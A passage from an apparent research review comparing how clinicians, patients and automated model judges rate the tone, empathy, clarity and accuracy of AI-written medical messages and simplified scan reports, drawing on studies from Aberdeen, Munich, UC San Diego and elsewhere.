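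The lay readers marked "Aim to totally cure your cancer" as false reassurance. The treatment may well have aimed at a cure, but "totally" makes success sound more likely than the report did. The clinicians marked the sentence about affairs as alarming, though it was apparently meant kindly, since ChatGPT went on to promise "peace of mind" from legal and financial planning. They also thought its advice to do a self-check every day would make a patient anxious.

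The clinicians found some of the empathy too sentimental for a clinical message. One thought "Remember you are not alone in this journey" would suit a company better than a doctor. Another comment was that it was unnecessary to tell a patient that "Your courage and strength during these times have been truly admirable." The clinicians raised these objections to excessive emotion even though the questionnaire had given "lack of emotional consideration" as an example of a language problem.

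Some of the factual errors could also have frightened patients. ChatGPT gave one patient's current level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer, as 5.0, when it had fallen to 0.2 after surgery. Other errors were merely odd, such as explaining "CNP" as "Certified Nurse Practitioner" when the letters were a doctor's initials.

The clinicians marked far more language problems than the lay readers did, and most of these were in the emails.

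| Task | Responses clinicians read | Language problems per response | Responses lay people read | Language problems per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the report to the patient | 8 | 0.88 | 6 | 0 |
| Advise the patient | 7 | 0.14 | 5 | 0 |
| Draft an email for the doctor to send | 5 | 5.00 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Advise the doctor | 7 | 1.00 | 8 | 0.13 |
| All tasks | 27 | 1.48 | 23 | 0.13 |

Based on the averages, the clinicians marked about 40 language problems, 25 of them in five emails. Without the emails, their average falls from 1.48 to about 0.7. A single very bad draft or very thorough reader could therefore explain much of the difference between tasks. The lay readers marked only about three language problems in total, too few to compare tasks.

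The lay readers complained about medical jargon, but Sun and colleagues counted those complaints as problems with content, so the gap between 1.48 and 0.13 doesn't mean that lay readers found the language easy. The two groups were close on content, where the clinicians found 1.70 problems per response and the lay readers found 1.52. The groups also read different numbers of responses to each task. The two cancer specialists had an advantage over the other readers because they had written the reports and had already looked for problems in the pilot.

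The clinicians' ratings were lowest for the emails too. On a five-point scale, they gave ChatGPT an average of 3.16 for handling the question well and 2.21 for meeting the standard required in clinical care. They gave the emails 2.4 and 1.75. Lay readers' ratings were higher, at 3.83 for handling the question and 3.33 for whether they would accept the answer from their own doctor. The clinicians seem to have thought that many answers were decent attempts but not good enough for clinical care.

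People who had had cancer took part only in the focus groups, where they complained that the answers were full of jargon, that much of the advice was generic, and that ChatGPT didn't explain what the information meant for them. One of the lay readers had made a similar point about active surveillance, which means monitoring a cancer without treating it straight away. He wanted to know why the doctors preferred it, but ChatGPT said only that his team was considering all the options.

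In Sun and colleagues' list of issues, only the clinicians raised wording that could distress patients. The focus groups did raise inappropriate empathy, but nearly a third of their participants were doctors. So the evidence that "affairs in order" would upset patients is a doctor's plausible prediction. It would be hard to justify testing it by asking real patients to read such a sentence about their own cancer.

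### Changes of meaning in simplified scan reports

Most of the Aberdeen language problems concerned vocabulary and tone, but when a model simplifies a scan report, an easier word can also change the diagnosis. Jeblick, Schachtner and colleagues (2023) showed this in *ChatGPT makes medicine easy to swallow* with three fictitious reports, on a knee, a brain and a patient with widespread cancer. They gave each report to the December 2022 version of ChatGPT fifteen times and asked it to "Explain this medical report to a child using simple language." Fifteen radiologists in Munich then each compared one simplified version of every report with the original. They highlighted errors and listed omissions and any harmful conclusions a patient might draw.

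The brain report described a growing mass and added "DD distant GBM manifestation". "DD" stands for differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a finding, and "GBM" is glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. The report named glioblastoma as a possibility, but ChatGPT often took "DD" for a final diagnosis, and in one version it wrote that the mass "is a type of cancer called a glioblastoma". One radiologist pointed out that the mass could have been something else, such as radionecrosis, which is tissue killed by radiotherapy.

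Other versions of the same report were instead too reassuring. In one, ChatGPT made up the statement that the patient's "brain does not seem to be damaged". In another, it described a mass that had almost doubled in size, to 22 millimetres, as a "small, abnormal growth that has gotten bigger". In a third, it called a marked increase in swelling "some extra fluid". Two patients with identical scans could therefore have asked the same question and come away with opposite ideas of how ill they were.

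In the report on widespread cancer, one version called metastases in the lungs "spots", though the doctors already knew they were cancer. "Spot" is a fair word for a small shadow that nobody has identified, like the one in the invented letter at the start. Another version said the patient's lymph nodes "might have cancer", although the original reported no evidence of new cancer there.

Asking the model to write for a child probably encouraged words like "spots". An earlier version of the paper, *ChatGPT Makes Medicine Easy to Swallow* (2022), lists several alternative prompts the team tried, including "Explain like I'm five". The team chose the final wording because it seemed to give the simplest and most stable results on a separate test report, but they did not check whether it was the safest. Asking for plain English for an adult might have produced fewer soothing words.

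The radiologists' overall ratings barely reflected these problems. The typical rating was "agree" for both factual correctness and completeness, and "disagree" for potential harm. Yet they highlighted incorrect passages in 23 of the 45 simplified reports and listed potentially harmful conclusions for 16. Only one radiologist read each version, so nobody knows how many of these objections a colleague would have shared.

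These results are now mainly of historical interest. Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, pooled this study with later work and estimated that 7.2% of simplified reports contained an error of any kind and 0.9% contained a clinically significant error, though the second figure came from only two studies. Clinicians also rated GPT-4 as more accurate than GPT-3.5, the model used in the Munich study, with scores of 4.77 and 4.09 out of 5.

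The two figures behind the fall from 51% to 7.2% don't measure quite the same thing. Jeblick and colleagues counted every report in which a radiologist had highlighted something, including imprecise or odd language. The pooled figure covers inaccurate, missing or invented information, and a reviewer looking for those might well accept "small growth" as true. Models have clearly become more accurate at this task, but it is harder to tell from error rates how often they still understate or overstate a correct finding.

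### What eye surgeons changed in draft answers

Asking doctors to edit drafts is a more practical test than asking them to mark faults, because it shows which faults they think are worth fixing. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a GPT-4o draft directly, and a third told GPT-4o what to change.

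The doctors left most drafts unchanged. They changed 34 of the 144 drafts that they could edit directly and 51 of the 144 that they could revise through instructions. Across both methods, they deleted redundant detail 63 times, added content 43 times, corrected wrong or ambiguous content 27 times and changed wording or structure for clarity only 9 times.

One correction removed a clear case of false reassurance. When asked whether doctors put a needle in the eye during surgery, GPT-4o had answered "No", and one doctor changed this to "Yes, needles are used in a standard way for some steps". Another draft contained advice to fast for six hours, which suits general anaesthesia. Cataract surgery usually needs only local anaesthesia, and the doctor said two hours was enough.

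Length bothered the doctors most. Their own answers averaged about 90 characters, or one short sentence, while GPT-4o's drafts still averaged more than 330 after editing. One surgeon said he would answer "Can I swim?" with "no, not for the first month", whereas the model was "overly cautious and ambivalent". The doctors also found the drafts too formal and tried to make them more conversational and reassuring. None of them complained that GPT-4o was too emotional.

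The doctors' edits didn't always make the text easier for patients. One replaced "ECCE" with another piece of jargon, "SICS", the abbreviation for a type of cataract surgery more common in India. The doctors also removed almost every closing "consult your doctor" line. That makes sense when a doctor is replying, and such a line is poor safety-netting anyway, but deleting it without adding something better leaves the patient with no safety-netting.

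Short answers can also be wrong. One answer told eye surgery patients, "Complete bed rest is not recommended. You can resume your daily activities." It was as direct as the surgeons wanted, but colleagues who didn't know how it had been produced rated it low on accuracy and high on potential for harm, presumably because patients need to avoid some activities after the operation.

The doctors probably disagreed with the drafts more often than they edited them. One surgeon left in advice to wait a week before washing one's hair, although he tells his own patients to wait two, because the draft was "not completely wrong". Another worried that reading so many drafts was changing how the doctors thought. No patients took part, so the study doesn't show whether they would have preferred the shorter versions.

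A long answer can also bury a warning. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), a study of health questions that rest on a false assumption, physicians examined ten answers in which GPT-5 had addressed the mistake. In three of them, the correction took up 5% or less of the text. Someone on a dangerous diet, for instance, may ask how to tell whether it is working. If the model warns against the diet but then explains what to monitor, the answer as a whole can make the diet look manageable.

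The same physicians found that models handled health anxiety poorly. If someone asked about a disease such as lymphoma, a model tended to discuss it without first asking about other symptoms. A doctor would normally find out whether lymphoma was at all likely before explaining it to a worried patient. Even if every sentence about the disease is correct and calmly worded, the patient may come away more convinced that they have it.

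### Drafts that could make an angry patient angrier

Cataract questions are mostly calm and practical. *Generative artificial intelligence responses to patient messages in the electronic health record* (Baxter, Longhurst and colleagues, 2024) used a harder set of 50 negative messages that patients had sent to doctors at UC San Diego Health in 2020. GPT-3.5 answered each message twice. It wrote the plain draft from the message alone, and the prompted draft with an added instruction to reply as the patient's physician, be concise and avoid mentioning that it was an AI. The team then compared the drafts with what the clinic's staff had done.

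One patient was furious that a doctor had stopped refilling a prescription for bupropion, an antidepressant, and planned to complain to medical boards and regulators. The plain draft suggested complaining to the doctor's supervisor, the state medical board and professional societies. The prompted draft apologised "as your physician" and then encouraged the patient to file a complaint. The staff dealt with the refill the same day.

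Baxter and colleagues count both drafts as risking escalation. Patients are entitled to complain, and it is fine to tell them how, but the drafts failed mainly because they did nothing about the missing medicine that had caused the anger. Similarly, when a patient felt that the doctor wasn't taking a problem seriously, the prompted draft offered only emotional reassurance ("Rest assured, I'm here to help"), while the doctor solved the problem without any, writing "Go ahead and start taking 150 mg" and sending a new prescription.

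Some drafts were more urgent than the facts required. A woman with pelvic pain asked whether her doctor had checked her for pelvic inflammatory disease, an infection of the reproductive organs. The doctor had, and the tests were negative. In the prompted draft, GPT-3.5 wrote that it was important to evaluate her for the disease and recommended an appointment. GPT-3.5 did not have her records, so it couldn't have given the reassuring answer, but a patient reading that draft would reasonably conclude that the doctor had missed something.

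Their other example of undue urgency is less convincing. A patient with 23 years of severe pain wrote that it was a miracle they had not killed themselves, and that they were constantly struggling to breathe. The prompted draft asked them to book an appointment "as soon as possible". The clinician's reply explained why the patient was not terminally ill and urged a "glass half-full" view, which Baxter and colleagues admit could seem dismissive. Based on the message alone, the draft's urgency looks like the better judgement. The prompted draft's worse fault was that it didn't mention suicide at all, although the plain draft had given the number of a suicide helpline.

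The staff often answered upset patients with a phone call or a visit, which a comparison of texts can't fully capture. The readers also worked at the same institution as the clinicians whose replies they used as the standard. Current models would probably avoid some of these mistakes, especially with access to the patient's records. A polite draft will still fail if the patient needs a decision that only the clinic can make.

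### Too much empathy or too little

The Aberdeen clinicians wanted less sentiment, but *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026), a study from Heidelberg and Oxford, mostly found too little feeling. The researchers examined twelve conversations, four each with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, from a trial in which members of the public asked chatbots about symptoms in invented scenarios. Two raters, who didn't know which model was which, scored each conversation as positive, neutral or negative on four qualities from a tool for assessing medical school applicants: sensitivity, structuring, non-intrusiveness and non-hostility.

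The chatbots were usually polite and factual but did little to acknowledge how the user might feel. In one conversation, a 26-year-old new mother said that she was exhausted and out of breath after minor effort. The chatbot replied that these were common symptoms of "angina or a heart attack" and moved on to other symptoms of heart disease. It mentioned anaemia, a much more likely explanation for a tired, pale woman who has recently given birth, only when she later asked for all the possible causes. When she asked whether her situation was urgent, it gave no clear answer.

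In another conversation, a chatbot first said that a user's stomach pain and vomiting were "likely to be short-lived". When told that the problem had lasted for months, it called the vomiting "a cause for concern" without explaining the change. The user asked twice whether they needed to see someone that day, and both times the chatbot replied that it had no information about that. The user got false reassurance and then alarm, with no safety-netting to help them decide what to do.

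When the chatbots did offer sympathy, they often offered it at the wrong moment. They said they were "sorry to hear" about the first complaint but expressed no sympathy when they raised a frightening diagnosis. This reverses the order in SPIKES, the protocol for breaking bad news, in which the doctor responds to emotion after giving the news.

One conversation that the raters praised for its sensitivity shows why warmth is a poor guide to safety. The chatbot called a tummy ache "really uncomfortable" and suggested working out the cause together. When the user described a bad pain that lasted up to an hour after big meals, the chatbot suggested indigestion or eating too quickly. It did not mention gallstones, a common cause of such pain, and recommended a doctor for severe or persistent pain only when the user asked about seeing one.

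Twelve conversations are too few to show how often any of this happens. The team also picked the longest ones, which may overrepresent frustrating exchanges, since users who get a clear answer probably stop sooner. The users were acting out a scenario, so the chatbots had less real distress to respond to. The study didn't compare the chatbots with doctors.

The Aberdeen and Heidelberg findings could differ because of the model, the task or the role the model plays. Models certainly differ. In *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026) gave three chatbots the same 67 cases of unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that may burst. They wrote each case in the patient's voice and added a statement of anxiety about either having treatment or going without it. A program then checked whether the start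 of each answer expressed empathy.

GPT-5.4 never opened an answer with empathy. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 48% of answers to patients who feared treatment and 28% of answers to those who feared going without it. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 40% and 85%. A clinician who read only one model's answers could conclude that chatbots are cold if the model was GPT-5.4, or effusive if it was Gemini. The percentages count only openings, and Claude often put validating phrases later in the answer.

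But the choice of model probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Aberdeen tested GPT-4, and Heidelberg's sample included its close successor, GPT-4o. Of GPT-4o's four conversations, one was rated positive for sensitivity, two neutral and one negative. Llama 3 received two positive ratings and two negative. Each model's ratings ranged from positive to negative across just four conversations about two scenarios, so something other than the model must matter too.

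The tasks also differed. In an email about cancer results, as in any letter, the writer has to express sympathy before seeing how the patient reacts, which encourages stock phrases. In a conversation about symptoms, the user reveals their worry gradually, and a chatbot can miss it each time. This could explain why clinicians found the most language problems in the Aberdeen emails, although that count also included jargon and Americanisms.

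The role probably matters most for the sentimental lines. A doctor who reads a draft email imagines signing it, and few doctors would tell a patient that their courage was "truly admirable", but nobody signs a chatbot's answer. The role may also change what a model writes, judging by one pair of drafts in Baxter and colleagues' study. The plain draft to the patient with 23 years of pain was sympathetic but impersonal. When told to answer as the patient's physician, the same model wrote "Your strength in facing these challenges is remarkable", which is very close to the line that the Aberdeen clinicians rejected. This is a single example, but only the instruction differed between the two drafts.

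The readers' standards may also explain some of the difference. Heidelberg's raters used a tool that rewards expressions of empathy, because medical schools want students who show it. The Aberdeen clinicians had no such scale and judged the text by what they would send to a British patient. Patients may apply another standard. In *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording*, patients at an emergency eye clinic found clinicians' discharge texts slightly more empathic than GPT-5's.

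The two sets of complaints are also more compatible than they look. A compliment on a patient's courage and a "sorry to hear that" before anyone knows what is wrong are both stock phrases that don't respond to anything specific. A patient who has just read "heart attack" needs to know how likely that is and what to do now. Amelung and colleagues similarly recommend putting frightening statements in context instead of training models to produce "superficial apologies and condolences".

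Asking a model to make a reply warmer may create new faults. In *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), two urologists read replies that a model had edited for empathy and marked four cases of false assurance or needless fear.

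## How clinicians, patients and automated judges rate the same tone

Close reading is too slow for hundreds of answers, so researchers comparing models with doctors at that scale usually have people score the answers. They collect real patients' questions, along with a doctor's answer to each, and put the same questions to a model. They delete giveaways such as "I am a chatbot", shuffle the answers and show them to raters who don't know which is which. The raters score each answer from 1 to 5 for quality and for empathy, and the researchers compare the averages.

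Hiding the source stops raters from marking an answer down just because a machine wrote it. But a numerical score records much less than an annotated answer. On a scale from "not at all empathetic" to "extremely empathetic", raters can't indicate that they found an answer gushing. A falsely reassuring answer may also score well because it sounds kind.

### Early comparisons with doctors

In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where doctors answer strangers for free, and put them to ChatGPT in December 2022. Three licensed health professionals judged each chatbot answer against the doctor's and preferred the chatbot's 78.6% of the time. They rated 45.1% of the chatbot's answers empathetic (a score of 4 or 5), compared with 4.6% of the doctors'.

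The chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the doctors' 52, according to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review of ten studies by Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026). An answer of 52 words leaves little room for sympathy after the advice. Ayers and colleagues found that the chatbot still scored higher when they compared it with only the longest of the doctors' answers, but those doctors were also writing for free to people they would never meet.

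In *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the difference in length by telling three chatbots to answer 200 cancer questions from the same forum in about 125 words each, the doctors' average. Six cancer physicians rated the answers, with three scoring each one.

| | Average words | Empathy (1–5) | Ease of reading (1–5) | Flesch-Kincaid grade |
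|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 125 | 2.43 | 3.07 | 10.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 136 | 3.17 | 3.42 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4 | 140 | 3.28 | 3.77 | 11.3 |
| Claude | 198 | 3.62 | 3.79 | 10.3 |

GPT-4's answers were only 12% longer than the doctors' but scored 0.85 points higher for empathy, so length can't fully explain the difference. It may have contributed, though, since Claude's answers ran well over the limit and scored highest. All the scores were modest. The doctors scored between poor (2) and acceptable (3), and the best chatbot scored between acceptable and good (4).

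The physicians also found the chatbots' answers easier to read, although the doctors' answers had the lowest reading grade level. Chen and colleagues suspect that the spelling, grammar and informal tone of forum posts put the raters off. They may be right, but cancer specialists' ratings are a poor guide to how easy patients would find the answers to read.

Forum posts are a poor substitute for a clinic's own replies. *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024) used private messages that patients had sent to three practices in New York. It compared GPT-4's draft replies with those that doctors, nurses and other staff had sent. GPT-4 wrote its drafts inside the record system, with access to details such as recent test results. Sixteen primary care physicians rated 243 replies, giving 344 ratings in total.

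Here the gap was much smaller. The drafts averaged 3.70 for communication and the staff's replies 3.38, and the two did not differ clearly on information. Of the replies they considered usable, the physicians called 37% of the drafts and 17% of the staff's replies empathetic. They blamed tone for 18 of the 40 low communication marks they gave staff replies, but for only 3 of the 27 they gave drafts. Their usual complaint about drafts was length. More seriously, they sometimes commented that drafts didn't reflect how urgent a problem was.

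The physicians hardly agreed with each other. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means that one doctor's score doesn't help predict another's, their agreement was 0.09 for communication and 0.01 for whether a draft was usable. An average over many ratings can still be informative, but if a clinic asks one doctor to approve the tone of its drafts, the approval mostly reflects that doctor's own preferences. The 16 physicians were also volunteers from a mailing list of 1,189.

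### What a standardised difference of 1.02 means

Richter and colleagues combined four studies and estimated that model answers scored 1.02 standard deviations higher for empathy than doctors' answers. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread, and dividing the gap between the two averages by it lets researchers combine studies that used different scales.

A standardized difference of 1.02 is a gap of about one point on a five-point scale if the scores have a standard deviation of one point. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the average model answer scores higher than about 85% of doctors' answers, and a randomly chosen model answer scores higher than a randomly chosen doctor's answer about three times in four. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.44 to 1.60, so the average model answer might score higher than as few as 67% or as many as 95% of doctors' answers.

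The four studies also disagreed by more than chance would explain. In a German study, ChatGPT averaged 4.18 out of 5 and the doctors 2.70. In a Chinese study of questions about inflammatory bowel disease, the averages were 3.98 and 3.95. Among 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis, ChatGPT scored 1.38 points higher on a scale from 10 to 50. That is about 3% of the scale's range and, unless the ratings varied unusually little, far less than one standard deviation. It is hard to see how results like these average out to 1.02.

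Two features of the review may help to explain it. Richter and colleagues had to estimate the spread of scores for some studies, and the standardised difference depends directly on the spread. Their methods section also lists Ayers and colleagues' study among the four pooled, while the results section has the bowel disease study in its place. The direction of the result is believable, since most of the ten studies favoured the model, but the figure of 1.02 deserves little weight.

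Raters still score more recent models above doctors who answer on forums. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026), raters judged health answers on ten criteria by saying whether they agreed that an answer was, for example, empathetic. They rated replies by doctors on Reddit more negatively than those from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on nine of the ten criteria, including empathy. They were also clearly less satisfied with GPT-5's empathy than with Gemini's, so newer models don't necessarily seem warmer.

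High marks for empathy do not mean that an answer is safe. In the German study *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024) told ChatGPT to write as if it were a physician. Doctors flagged a few of its answers as potentially harmful, but they flagged more of the human experts' answers. According to Richter and colleagues, patients who rated the same answers could not identify the potentially harmful ones and scored them highly too. High scores from patients therefore can't rule out false reassurance.

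People do not always prefer the more empathetic answer. In a Chinese study of questions from autistic people, ChatGPT scored highest for empathy, but raters chose the doctors' answers more often (47% against 35%) and found them more useful.

### When patients and families do the rating

Most of the early raters were clinicians, but the answers are meant for patients. Chen, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) therefore showed answers from the earlier cancer study to 45 people with current or past cancer in *Patient perceptions of empathy in physician and artificial intelligence chatbot responses*. They added answers from a newer version of Claude, with and without a series of extra prompts meant to bring out empathy.

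| | Average words | Empathy rated by patients | Empathy rated by physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100 | 2.01 | 2.24 |
| Claude, first version | 192 | 3.35 | 3.51 |
| Claude, second version | 152 | 3.72 | not rated |
| Claude, second version with extra prompts | 187 | 4.11 | not rated |

Patients and physicians ranked the doctors and the first version of Claude in the same order, but patients scored both slightly lower. The physicians had slightly overestimated how caring the answers would seem to patients, including answers written by other doctors. On individual answers, the two groups' scores were only moderately correlated.

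*Empathy AI in healthcare* reports that longer responses tend to get higher ratings for compassion, and all three sets of Claude's answers in the table were longer than the doctors'. But the second version's answers were shorter than the first's and scored higher. With the extra prompts, the score rose by a further 0.39 points, and the answers were about as long as the first version's. Wording clearly matters as well, though no comparison here matches doctors' and models' answers word for word.

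The patients were an atypical group, mostly white men over 65, and they were reading answers to other people's questions. The team had planned to recruit 200 but stopped at 45 because the difference was already clear. Stopping early tends to exaggerate a difference, but probably not enough to account for a gap of two points on a five-point scale.

Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, studied how much warmth matters compared with other factors. They had GPT-4o answer 40 questions about children's infections in four styles: brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic. Each of 191 American caregivers read six answers and rated each one on eight qualities and overall satisfaction, producing 1,146 sets of ratings.

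Caregivers tended to give higher overall scores to answers they rated as warmer, although nearly half had said before reading anything that warmth was of low or very low importance. With the other qualities held constant, each extra point for warmth multiplied the odds of a higher overall score by 1.48. Usefulness mattered most, multiplying the odds by 2.53 per point, while covering many aspects of a question made no clear difference.

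The caregivers rated how satisfied they were with an answer's warmth, not how warm it was, so a score of 1 could mean that they found the answer cold or that they found it gushing. The result suggests that readers are happier when the warmth suits them, not that warmer answers please them more, and they differed about what suited them. Of the eight qualities, they agreed least about warmth, at 0.38 on an index where 1 means that everyone gave the same score and 0 means that scores were evenly spread. They agreed most about accuracy, at 0.64.

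The caregivers' comments show the same split. In positive comments, 118 praised an answer's tone, while 77 negative comments called an answer cold and 37 called it too emotional. Eighteen people wanted no empathy from a chatbot, and some described it as "super fake" or "patronizing". These counts probably understate how often a warm answer annoys people, because only one of the four styles was meant to be warm, and the other three-quarters of the prepared answers could be expected to draw complaints about coldness.

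The most common complaints were that answers were too long (120 comments) and that they lacked detail (116). An answer can have both problems. Huang and colleagues found that the missing detail was often which symptoms to watch for and when to seek help. This advice is called safety-netting, and one parent said that including it "could have reassured concerned parents". A clear instruction about when to call may therefore comfort some readers more than a sympathetic sentence of about the same length.

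Parents and doctors can also differ on how helpful a text is. In Han and colleagues' *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework* (2026), GPT-4o mini summarised notes on 50 children in a heart intensive care unit. Two parents and two heart specialists read each summary. On a four-point scale, the parents' average helpfulness ratings were between 3.25 and 3.36. The specialists, asked how helpful the summaries would be for a family, averaged 2.97.

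The specialists somewhat underestimated how much families would value the summaries. They could also see omissions and imprecise statements that a parent would miss, so some of their caution may have been justified. The parents rated the summaries easy to read, even though the average reading grade was 10.6 and the prompt had asked for 6 to 8. All ten had children with heart conditions, and some came from an advocacy group, so they presumably knew much of the vocabulary already. None was reading about their own child, so the ratings don't show how the wording would feel to a frightened parent.

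### Surgeons as judges of clarity

*Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Simplifications of Shoulder MRI Reports* (Erdem, Kirilmaz and colleagues, 2026) shows the opposite error. GPT-5 rewrote 100 shoulder MRI reports for readers with a high-school education. Three orthopaedic surgeons compared each rewrite with the original, and 100 volunteers without medical training read one rewrite each.

The surgeons' median score was 5 out of 5 for accuracy, completeness, clarity and low risk of misleading the patient. For 98 of the 100 reports, all three surgeons rated clarity 4 or higher. The volunteers were less sure that they had understood.

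| Statement about the simplified report | Volunteers who agreed (%) |
|---|---|
| Understood the terms | 47 |
| Understood the shoulder condition | 56 |
| Could identify the important findings | 58 |
| Felt informed by a doctor | 72 |
| Understood the next steps | 75 |
| Found the text appropriate for patients | 80 |

A surgeon who discusses torn tendons every day can't easily tell which words another reader won't understand. When surgeons rate clarity, they are predicting how well someone else will understand the text, and these three were too optimistic. The small language models in Keng and Sun's tests also had trouble spotting jargon.

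The comparison is limited because the surgeons judged the text while the volunteers judged their own understanding, and because the 53% who did not agree that they understood the terms include people who chose the neutral answer. Nobody took a comprehension test, so the volunteers may have understood less than they reported. Nearly two-thirds of them had a university degree, and graduates reported better understanding than the rest, so a more typical group would probably have reported worse understanding.

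The volunteers' answers also show that asking whether a text is "appropriate" is a poor test of clarity, because many of them approved of a report whose terms they did not fully understand. They may have been responding to its polite tone and tidy headings, or thought the advice on next steps was enough. Someone can follow "see an orthopaedic surgeon" without knowing what a labral tear is, but will find it harder to judge how serious the problem is.

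The surgeons could check for understatement because they had the original reports, whereas the volunteers saw only the simplified versions and had no way to notice it. Twenty of the 100 texts received a score of 3 or lower from at least one surgeon. Erdem and colleagues rechecked those texts and found that the model had left out findings or made them sound smaller or milder than they were, which they note can falsely reassure a patient even if the rest of the text is accurate.

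One surgeon gave 32 of the 39 low scores, and no text got a low score from two surgeons on the same quality. When only one of three surgeons objects, the median doesn't show it, so up to a fifth of the texts could have a real problem despite their perfect medians. The usual agreement statistics don't settle whether they do, because one formula put agreement above 0.9 and another put it at about zero. The first was high because the surgeons agreed that nearly all the texts were good, and the second was low because they did not agree on which ones were worse.

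This suggests that a clinic checking simplified reports should ask clinicians to compare each one with the original and look for findings that have become milder. It should ask lay readers to say or, better still, show what they understood.

### When a language model does the rating

Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use an automated judge, a language model that scores another model's text. This works only if the judge's scores resemble people's. *EmplifAI* (She, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) tested this resemblance with a Japanese collection of short conversations about living with chronic illness. Several models received 100 situations, each paired with an emotion, and wrote an exchange between a patient and a supporter for each one. Gemini 2.5 Flash and three online workers scored each exchange from 1 to 5 on seven qualities.

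The results for the two strongest models were very different. The correlations compare the judge's scores with people's across the 100 exchanges.

| | o3-pro: judge | o3-pro: people | Correlation | DeepSeek: judge | DeepSeek: people | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General empathy | 5.00 | 4.03 | none | 4.25 | 4.04 | 0.72 |
| Empathy for the specific emotion | 4.99 | 3.94 | 0.16 | 4.23 | 3.92 | 0.74 |
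| Sense of security | 5.00 | 3.87 | none | 4.27 | 3.99 | 0.76 |
| Harmlessness | 5.00 | 4.21 | none | 4.32 | 4.30 | 0.59 |
| Staying on topic | 4.98 | 4.46 | −0.04 | 4.16 | 4.21 | 0.79 |

"None" means that the judge gave every exchange a 5, so no correlation can be calculated. The other correlations for OpenAI's o3-pro were all close to zero. Correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.79 for DeepSeek and from 0.37 to 0.65 for two smaller Japanese models.

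The near-zero correlation mostly reflects a ceiling, because a judge that gives nearly everything a 5 can't rank the exchanges. The averages are more worrying, because the judge put o3-pro well ahead of DeepSeek on every quality, while people rated the two about equally for empathy and gave DeepSeek slightly higher marks for harmlessness and sense of security. A developer who relied on the judge would have chosen o3-pro and expected patients to notice an advantage that people didn't see.

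The researchers then examined the exchanges on which the judge and the human raters differed most. In some, the supporter played by o3-pro pointed out a patient's mistake and added that it was not too late to correct it. The judge found nothing wrong with these polite, constructive replies. The human raters wanted the supporter to acknowledge the patient's frustration first, and some of the advice could have put more pressure on someone who was already struggling. When asked to explain its scores, Gemini, the judge, cited formality, accuracy and suitable advice. A model's explanation is weak evidence of how it reached a score, but this one is consistent with the judge's approval of polite, constructive replies.

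The team concludes that a judge should be more capable than the models it scores. That might help, but a more capable judge could still rate solutions above sympathy if its makers trained it to. Judges of similar strength can also disagree, as GPT-4o and Claude did in Yao and colleagues' study. The human raters were online workers, not patients, and preferences in Japan may not hold elsewhere. O3-pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash are now old, and newer judges may do better. A team that uses one should still compare its ratings with people's on the best models it plans to test, since agreement on weak models did not extend to the strongest one here.

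### Are models more empathetic than doctors?

The best evidence that model answers are more empathetic is that many kinds of raters judge them so. Cancer specialists, cancer patients and German patients all did, without knowing the source. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (2025) repeated Ayers and colleagues' comparison of chatbot and physician answers with a large group of online volunteers and got the same result. It also coded what the answers contained. The chatbot more often acknowledged the person's feelings, praised them for seeking help and encouraged follow-up, and it seemed less hurried. Readers were therefore responding to more than the greater length of its answers.

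But these studies mostly compare a chatbot with a doctor who is writing briefly to a stranger. The chatbot's lead in communication shrank to 0.32 points when Small and colleagues used real replies from clinics, and clinicians scored slightly higher than GPT-5 in the emergency eye clinic study. Doctors may do better when they know the patient and have a reason to take care. In the bowel disease study, which used excerpts from consultations with several turns, raters found ChatGPT less empathetic than the doctors, perhaps because it missed cues from one turn to the next.

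Blinded ratings are less suited to testing the objection that a model's empathy is insincere, because raters aren't told that a model wrote the answer. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* varied what volunteers believed about who wrote each answer. They rated answers as more empathetic when they thought a doctor had written them, regardless of who had actually written them. The highest ratings went to chatbot answers that they believed were a doctor's. A clinic that sends a model's draft under a doctor's name creates the same situation, and the patient's good opinion of the draft then depends on a false belief.

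Richter and colleagues describe four experiments, with 556 participants in total, in which people rated a model's supportive messages as more compassionate than those of trained counsellors, even when told that AI had written them. The messages were addressed to other people, which may have made the wording easier to admire.

*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (2026) rejects the objection that AI cannot feel, arguing that it sets a stricter standard than health care normally uses, where empathy means understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. That definition seems fair to a tired doctor who says the right thing without feeling much. But a score for one written answer mainly measures the communication. It can't show whether the writer understood the patient, which was the main subject of the Japanese raters' complaints about o3-pro.

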